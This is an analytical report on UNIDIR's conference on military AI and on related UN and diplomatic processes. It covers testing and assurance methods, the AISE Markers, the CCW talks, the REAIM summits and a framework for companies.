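In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Guangyu Qiao-Franco of Radboud University told the 2025 conference that this was a concrete result of long-running "track-2" dialogue (unofficial talks) between American and Chinese academics. Afina and Mannsperger repeat the claim, adding "at least in part", and refer readers to the dialogue between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

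The claim is plausible, since scholars can try out wording that officials are not yet free to propose, and some scholars report back to their governments. But governments were also working on the same point. The United States, Britain and France had publicly made this commitment in 2022. In May 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to do the same, and American and Chinese officials held their own talks on AI in Geneva. Afina and Mannsperger cite no official or document that traces the statement to the scholars. Interviews with the people who negotiated the statement could establish whether the scholars influenced it.

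The statement is also modest. It does not define control, has no means of verification, and leaves both countries free to use AI in the warning systems that would inform a president's decision. Qiao-Franco still had good reason to mention it, because many people assume that rivalry rules out any cooperation on AI, and governments that believe this will not try to cooperate.

At the second conference, Xiao Qian returned for a half-hour session on building US–China norms for AI and national security. The other speakers were David Edelman of MIT and Brookings and Tim Rutherford of the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity. Neither edition had an American official on the programme, so this was probably the closest the conference came to a conversation between the two countries. Shen had addressed UN talks on military AI four days earlier. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament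 Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) summarises his speech as being about preventing risks and giving the UN an appropriate role, and does not mention export controls.

### What tests can establish

In den Bosch's proposal to share testing methods depends on armies having good ones. Ben Fawcett of Advai explained in 2025 that a full validation has three parts. For a program that picks out tanks in drone video, reliability testing checks whether it finds as many tanks as its maker claims. Robustness testing uses scenes unlike those in its training data, such as heavy snow or a ruined town. In security testing, specialists try to fool the program, for instance with painted patterns that make a bus look like a tank.

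Success in one part is little evidence of success in the others, and each needs different expertise. Security is especially hard because, as Afina and Mannsperger explain, an attacker can do harm without disabling the program. A few false alarms may make commanders hesitate, and a false alarm that gets into an intelligence assessment may reach allied armies before anyone notices the mistake.

Fawcett wanted developers to test throughout a project, just as engineers apply known principles while designing a bridge rather than waiting to see whether it stands. Sully added that technical courses rarely teach people how to make AI systems fail, so organisations that buy these systems often cannot check the developer's claims. Arnaud Valli of Comand AI said that armies combine systems from several companies and countries, and that nobody can reliably predict how the whole will behave from tests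 of each part.

Jane Pinelis and Kerstin Vignard of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory distinguished "responsible AI" from "assurance", two terms that people often confuse. Responsible AI sets out the requirements that a system and the people behind it should meet. Assurance means measuring and documenting how far the system meets them. Without assurance, nobody can check a defence ministry's promises about responsible AI, but assurance without those requirements could show that a system meets a harmful specification very well.

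Pinelis and Vignard also preferred the term "trustworthiness" to "trust", because trust has hundreds of definitions and is hard to measure. A trustworthy system, used correctly, reliably does what it should and does not do what it should not. Evidence of trustworthiness applies only to the setting in which testers gathered it, so an army that moves a system from the desert to a city has to show again that the system is trustworthy.

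Good results do not guarantee that people will trust a system. Alexa Timlick and Simon Polichinel von der Maase of PRIO described a program that forecast armed conflict accurately but failed to win over its intended users, whatever performance figures they saw. The two researchers concluded that the users were right to hold back, because they could not see how the program worked or when it would fail. They presented four requirements, which they call ACTS:

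- auditable: developers record the data sources, model versions and performance, and keep checking after deployment;
- controllable: a person can always stop or correct the system, and staff practise doing so;
- transparent: the system gives users the information they need in a form they understand, much as a car's dashboard does;
- secure: the system raises the alarm quickly when something unusual happens.

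One of their examples was a trading firm that installed new software on seven of its eight servers, had no automatic check to catch the omission, and suffered a disaster within 45 minutes. The details match Knight Capital, which lost more than 400 million dollars in 2012. A loud, early alarm might have prevented most of that loss. The forecast example is weaker evidence for ACTS, because the forecast's users may have had other reasons to ignore it, such as the political risk of acting on a prediction of war. Afina and Mannsperger also do not report whether users put more trust in a version built to the four requirements.

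Drexx Laggui of the Philippines' Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center said that when a system fails, investigators should start with how the army bought it, then examine the test results, the record of known faults, the training data and the source code. Armies often classify these materials. The systems are also opaque, since a large language model can have hundreds of billions of parameters and produce more logs than people can read. Other AI systems can now do much of the reading, so the volume matters less than it did in 2025. But a log of inputs and outputs does not show why the model produced a particular output, which is why Afina and Mannsperger treat explainability as a precondition for accountability.

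An army can give its own investigators clearance to see secret evidence, but sharing that evidence with a rival state is much harder. If Indian software mistook herders for Chinese soldiers and a patrol opened fire, the software's logs would be India's best proof that the shooting was a mistake, but sharing them would also reveal to China what Indian sensors can see. A joint mechanism of the kind Kori proposed would have to settle in advance what each side must hand over.

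## What the conference produces and how it feeds into United Nations processes

Participants adopt no declaration, so the conference's only outputs are recordings, posters, and UNIDIR's own reports. UNIDIR also ran a series of webinars in the months before the second edition.

UNIDIR claims a larger role for the conference than this suggests, describing it in June 2026 as a "channel for substantive input" into national, regional and international rule-making. If that is right, there should be some evidence of the conference's influence in the documents that governments and UN offices wrote afterwards.

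### The AISE Markers

The conference's main written product is the AISE Markers, a set of three reports on governance, technology and use cases. UNIDIR published them in June 2026, about fifteen months after the conference they describe. Afina and Mannsperger say the series is meant to help each conference build on the one before. The first set came too late for outside speakers to use in their proposals, because the call for abstracts had closed in April. UNIDIR's staff may have used the drafts when they chose the programme.

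The governance report will probably be most useful to officials writing a national strategy, because it includes case studies of the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and China. According to the Dutch study, data governance is about 80 per cent of the work of getting an AI system running, and the defence ministry started with logistics because its data were in the best order there. In the Emirati study, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, prefers developing technology jointly with foreign partners to buying it finished and adding safeguards later. He gives the example of the country's first remote sensing satellites, for which Emirati and South Korean partners shared intellectual property. Each study relies mainly on one official from the country concerned, so readers learn how the government describes its policy but very little about whether the policy works.

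The organisers also report on their own event. Afina helped run the conference, spoke on a panel and then co-wrote the reports, which include Afina's own argument about the law. However, footnotes name the speaker behind most points.

UNIDIR's page for the 2026 conference links to a recording of the whole event but lists no report. If the Markers keep to their first timetable, reports on the 2026 conference will appear shortly before a third edition, and their material on AI agents will be badly out of date by then.

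Other people have used the conference to launch projects. In 2025 Klaudia Klonowska of the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, gave the first public presentation of a planned manual on the law that applies to AI in warfare. The manual will cover the laws of war, human rights law, criminal law and the rules on when states may use force. Military lawyers may well consult such a manual more often than any conference report, although the credit would belong to its authors.

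### Two weeks before a deadline

UNIDIR's case that the conference influences UN processes depends heavily on timing. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI, by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed. Two Assembly resolutions on AI earlier that year had deliberately excluded military uses. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a web page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect views and report on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons.

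UNODA wrote to governments in February 2025 and asked them to reply by 11 April, two weeks after the conference. Guterres published replies from 31 states, with a summary and conclusions, in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025). Twenty-five of the replies are dated 10 or 11 April, so most of these governments could still have added ideas their diplomats had picked up in Geneva.

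There is little sign of the conference in Guterres's survey of initiatives or in the thirty replies from states. Guterres lists summits, regional meetings and an informal Security Council meeting held a week after the conference, but he does not name the conference itself. He notes only that states took part in activities organised by UNODA and UNIDIR. None of the states mentions the conference either, though several described other events. Mexico praised a dialogue run by UNODA, Chile described a regional workshop it had hosted, and Greece announced a conference in Athens.

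This is weak evidence, since diplomats seldom credit a panel discussion. Looking for the ideas themselves is more useful. The closest match is in the Dutch reply, dated 7 April, which argued that more human control does not ensure more responsible AI and that the right degree of control depends on the case. Davidovic had made a similar argument in Geneva ten days earlier, but the Dutch probably held this view already, since national positions rarely change that quickly. Singapore's reply set out four principles it had announced in 2021, and China's drew on an initiative from 2023. Officials from both countries had presented the same policies at the conference. None of the thirty replies uses Davidovic's three questions about human involvement as a framework.

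Guterres ended his report by recommending that states take concrete steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. Izumi Nakamitsu, the head of UNODA, had made a similar point at the conference, where she said that only the UN could host inclusive talks and pointed to working groups and scientific panels as models. She was more likely telling participants what the UN already wanted than learning it from them, since UNODA also gathered the views for Guterres's report.

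### What UNIDIR does without the conference

UNIDIR has more direct ways to reach governments than the conference. It sent Guterres its own paper, which he published with the other submissions. Germany mentions in its reply that it belongs to UNIDIR's expert network on the governance of military AI. In 2025 UNIDIR published *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, a road map for future policy. Its researchers also run regional consultations, where officials discuss their difficulties at length. If one of UNIDIR's ideas appears in a resolution, it more likely came from this work than from a half-hour conference talk.

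The organisations that spoke at the conference could also make their views known to the United Nations without it. The General Assembly had invited views from civil society, researchers and industry, and Guterres published papers from the ICRC, Stop Killer Robots and Project Ploughshares, among others. Microsoft, the conference's co-sponsor, was the only company to send its views by the deadline. RAISE and the conference apparently brought no other company into the process.

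### The June 2026 exchanges

The General Assembly followed up with resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that an overwhelming majority of states supported it. According to UNODA, the Assembly decided to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. UNODA would then write a factual summary for that autumn's session of the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the Assembly.

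This was much less than the process Guterres had recommended, because states disagreed about what they wanted in their replies of April 2025. Singapore was open to a working group for all UN members, which could have met for years. South Korea thought it was too early for legally binding rules. Russia opposed any new forum and wanted to keep the subject in the CCW expert group and the UN Disarmament Commission, which makes recommendations to the General Assembly. Most states found it easier to accept three days of talks with no text to negotiate.

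The exchanges ran from 15 to 17 June, and the second conference opened the next morning. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants shared Pakistan's worry that AI leaves people too little time to decide, and that they also discussed the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used that year to help identify targets in Iran. The United States did not attend, so no American official was there to explain how the system worked or how people had checked its results.

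States considered measures including a binding ban on AI in targeting, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. They did not reach consensus on any of them, and Russia firmly rejected binding measures. NDTV reported that India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines". Several governments had used the same phrase in their replies the year before. Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. Song Si-jin proposed that states spend the following months considering what the General Assembly might do next.

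Because the conference came after the exchanges, it could only influence what governments did with them. The last session on 19 June dealt with the way ahead, and Song, Shen and the French ambassador, Anne Lazar-Sury, were on one of its two panels. They were good choices, but diplomats who wanted to understand how AI systems fail, or how an army tests them, would have gained more from hearing about this before the official talks. UNIDIR could reverse the order if states meet again.

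The exchanges also make the conference less unusual, because UNIDIR is no longer the only body that provides a mixed audience. UNODA (2026) quotes the Assembly's decision to open the exchanges fully to international organisations, the ICRC, academics, civil society and industry as well as states. Stop Killer Robots made a statement at the exchanges, although it was on neither conference agenda. What people said there could also go into a summary for the First Committee. UNIDIR can still offer longer technical talks and more company speakers, and its speakers do not have to present a national position.

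*AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, says the exchanges could lead to a permanent forum that brings the scattered initiatives together. It also warns that the great powers are reluctant to make rules jointly. The First Committee had to decide on any next step in autumn 2026. States can settle disagreements by voting there, unlike in the CCW expert group.

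### Where governments draft texts

Four forums now deal with overlapping parts of the subject, often with the same diplomats:

| Forum | Who takes part | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| UNIDIR conference | Anyone who registers | Reports by UNIDIR |
| UN informal exchanges | All UN members, organisations, companies, academics | A factual summary by UNODA |
| CCW expert group | States in the treaty, with observers | Elements of an agreement, by consensus |
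| REAIM summits | Invited states, with companies and academics in some sessions | Voluntary declarations |

The CCW expert group works only on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding, and to report to the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026. Robert in den Bosch briefed UN members on this work as the group's chair in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. He also spoke at the 2025 UNIDIR conference, so an idea raised there could easily reach the expert group without any written record.

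The group met in March 2026 and again from 31 August to 4 September. Stop Killer Robots' statements at the later session concern numbered paragraphs on how to characterise the weapons and on human control, so delegates were discussing specific wording. Participants at the conference do not do this.

The main proposal is to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Italy, for example, would prohibit those that armies cannot use in line with the laws of war, and regulate the others through a new protocol to the CCW. Egypt and Pakistan also want a binding prohibition. Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions, but it calls the CCW's expert group the best place to discuss military AI, probably in part because any state in the group can block an agreement. Egypt complained in its reply to Guterres that the group had made minimal progress. France was already asking for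 a new mandate so that the group could continue after 2026.

Supporters of a treaty have therefore also turned to the General Assembly. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes how the discussion of autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York in 2025. The Assembly held two days of consultations that May. A majority there could start negotiations even if Russia objected, but the resulting treaty would not bind states that refused to join, and these might include the ones with the most advanced weapons. The Review Conference could open negotiations within the CCW, but only if no state party objected.

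States disagree about whether to discuss autonomous weapons separately from other military AI. Mexico warned Guterres against fragmenting the subject, and Egypt wanted any discussion of military AI to give these weapons priority. The Netherlands regards the two discussions as complementary. UNIDIR's conference can cover both subjects together, which is useful because they often involve the same technology. A program that finds targets for a human commander can also find them for an autonomous drone.

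### REAIM and the problem of membership

Before the General Assembly took up military AI, most diplomacy on it took place at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in February 2023, and 58 countries, including the host, agreed on a Call to Action there. South Korea held the second in Seoul in September 2024. That summit produced a Blueprint for Action, which China did not endorse. Spain held the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed its declaration, and neither China nor the United States did.

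These texts are voluntary. In its reply to Guterres, Russia called the summits non-inclusive and divisive, and accused Western states of trying to entrench their own approach outside the UN. Vadim Kozyulin made a more practical version of this argument at the 2025 conference, saying that states with no part in writing the rules keep both a reason and a right to contest them, and may reopen questions that everyone else thought were settled. UNIDIR's regional consultations found that even some participating states worry about whether a forum outside the UN can last.

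Song defended REAIM at the same conference as an incubator for ideas and for "gradual norm development". REAIM's record partly supports him. Within weeks of the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea, which had organised the first two summits, put resolution 79/239 to the General Assembly, taking an approach developed by a small group of willing states to the full UN membership. Nobody can yet trace a comparable path from UNIDIR's conference to a UN resolution. But the result in A Coruña suggests that a forum like REAIM is of limited use once the strongest military powers lose interest.

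UNIDIR's conference is more inclusive, with officials from both Russia and China on the platform in 2026. It can include them partly because it does not require them to commit to anything. If UNIDIR had tried to negotiate a closing declaration, the arguments that divided states on 17 June would have started again two days later.

REAIM also led to a more detailed study, *Responsible by Design*, published in September 2025 by the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Dutch foreign ministry set up the commission at the first summit, with 17 commissioners and 31 expert advisers, all serving in a personal capacity. The commission starts from existing international law, including environmental law and the rules on when states may go to war, then looks for gaps. It had a panel at UNIDIR's conference six months before the report came out, so its members could hear objections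 in time to consider them. It also sent its views directly to Guterres.

### A framework for companies

UNIDIR's most concrete project in this area is a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain. The institute began work on it between the two conferences and, in mid-2026, was still developing it with the UN human rights office, in consultation with companies and governments. The framework will be voluntary, and UNIDIR wants it to turn existing law and norms into measures that companies can carry out.

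At the 2025 conference, Tim Engelhardt and Isabel Ebert of the UN human rights office applied the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to data used for security and defence. Under these principles, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should look for harm their work may cause, try to prevent it, and help to remedy it. Engelhardt and Ebert recommended systematic checks for human rights risks, with adequate staff and funding, and procedures for reporting data leaks and misuse. They also argued that companies still have responsibilities for their digital products after selling them.

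That last point will be the hardest for an arms maker. A company that sells a targeting program may keep updating it for years, so it can influence later use more than the maker of a shell can. It may also learn from its own engineers that the customer is using the program in ways that endanger civilians. A useful framework would set out what the company should do then, such as warn the customer, withhold an update or end the contract. Armed forces may resist, since few ministries want a supplier able to switch off a system during a war. Companies could also lose orders to competitors that ignore the framework.

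The obvious place for this argument in the 2026 programme was the panel on norms and industry practice, where Karimian and Ben Hassine spoke alongside Anke Allenhoefer of Helsing, Emelie Roer-Eide of Kongsberg and Alex Tsado of Udu Technologies. The agenda does not name the framework, but the framework's two sponsors had brought together some of the companies it is meant for.

Of UNIDIR's current projects, the framework is where the conference could most plausibly make a difference. UNIDIR runs the conference and is co-writing the framework, which it can finish without the consent of Russia or the United States. If the final text covers what happens after a sale, and companies such as Helsing and Kongsberg adopt it, readers could compare it with the recordings to see which provisions people argued over in Geneva.
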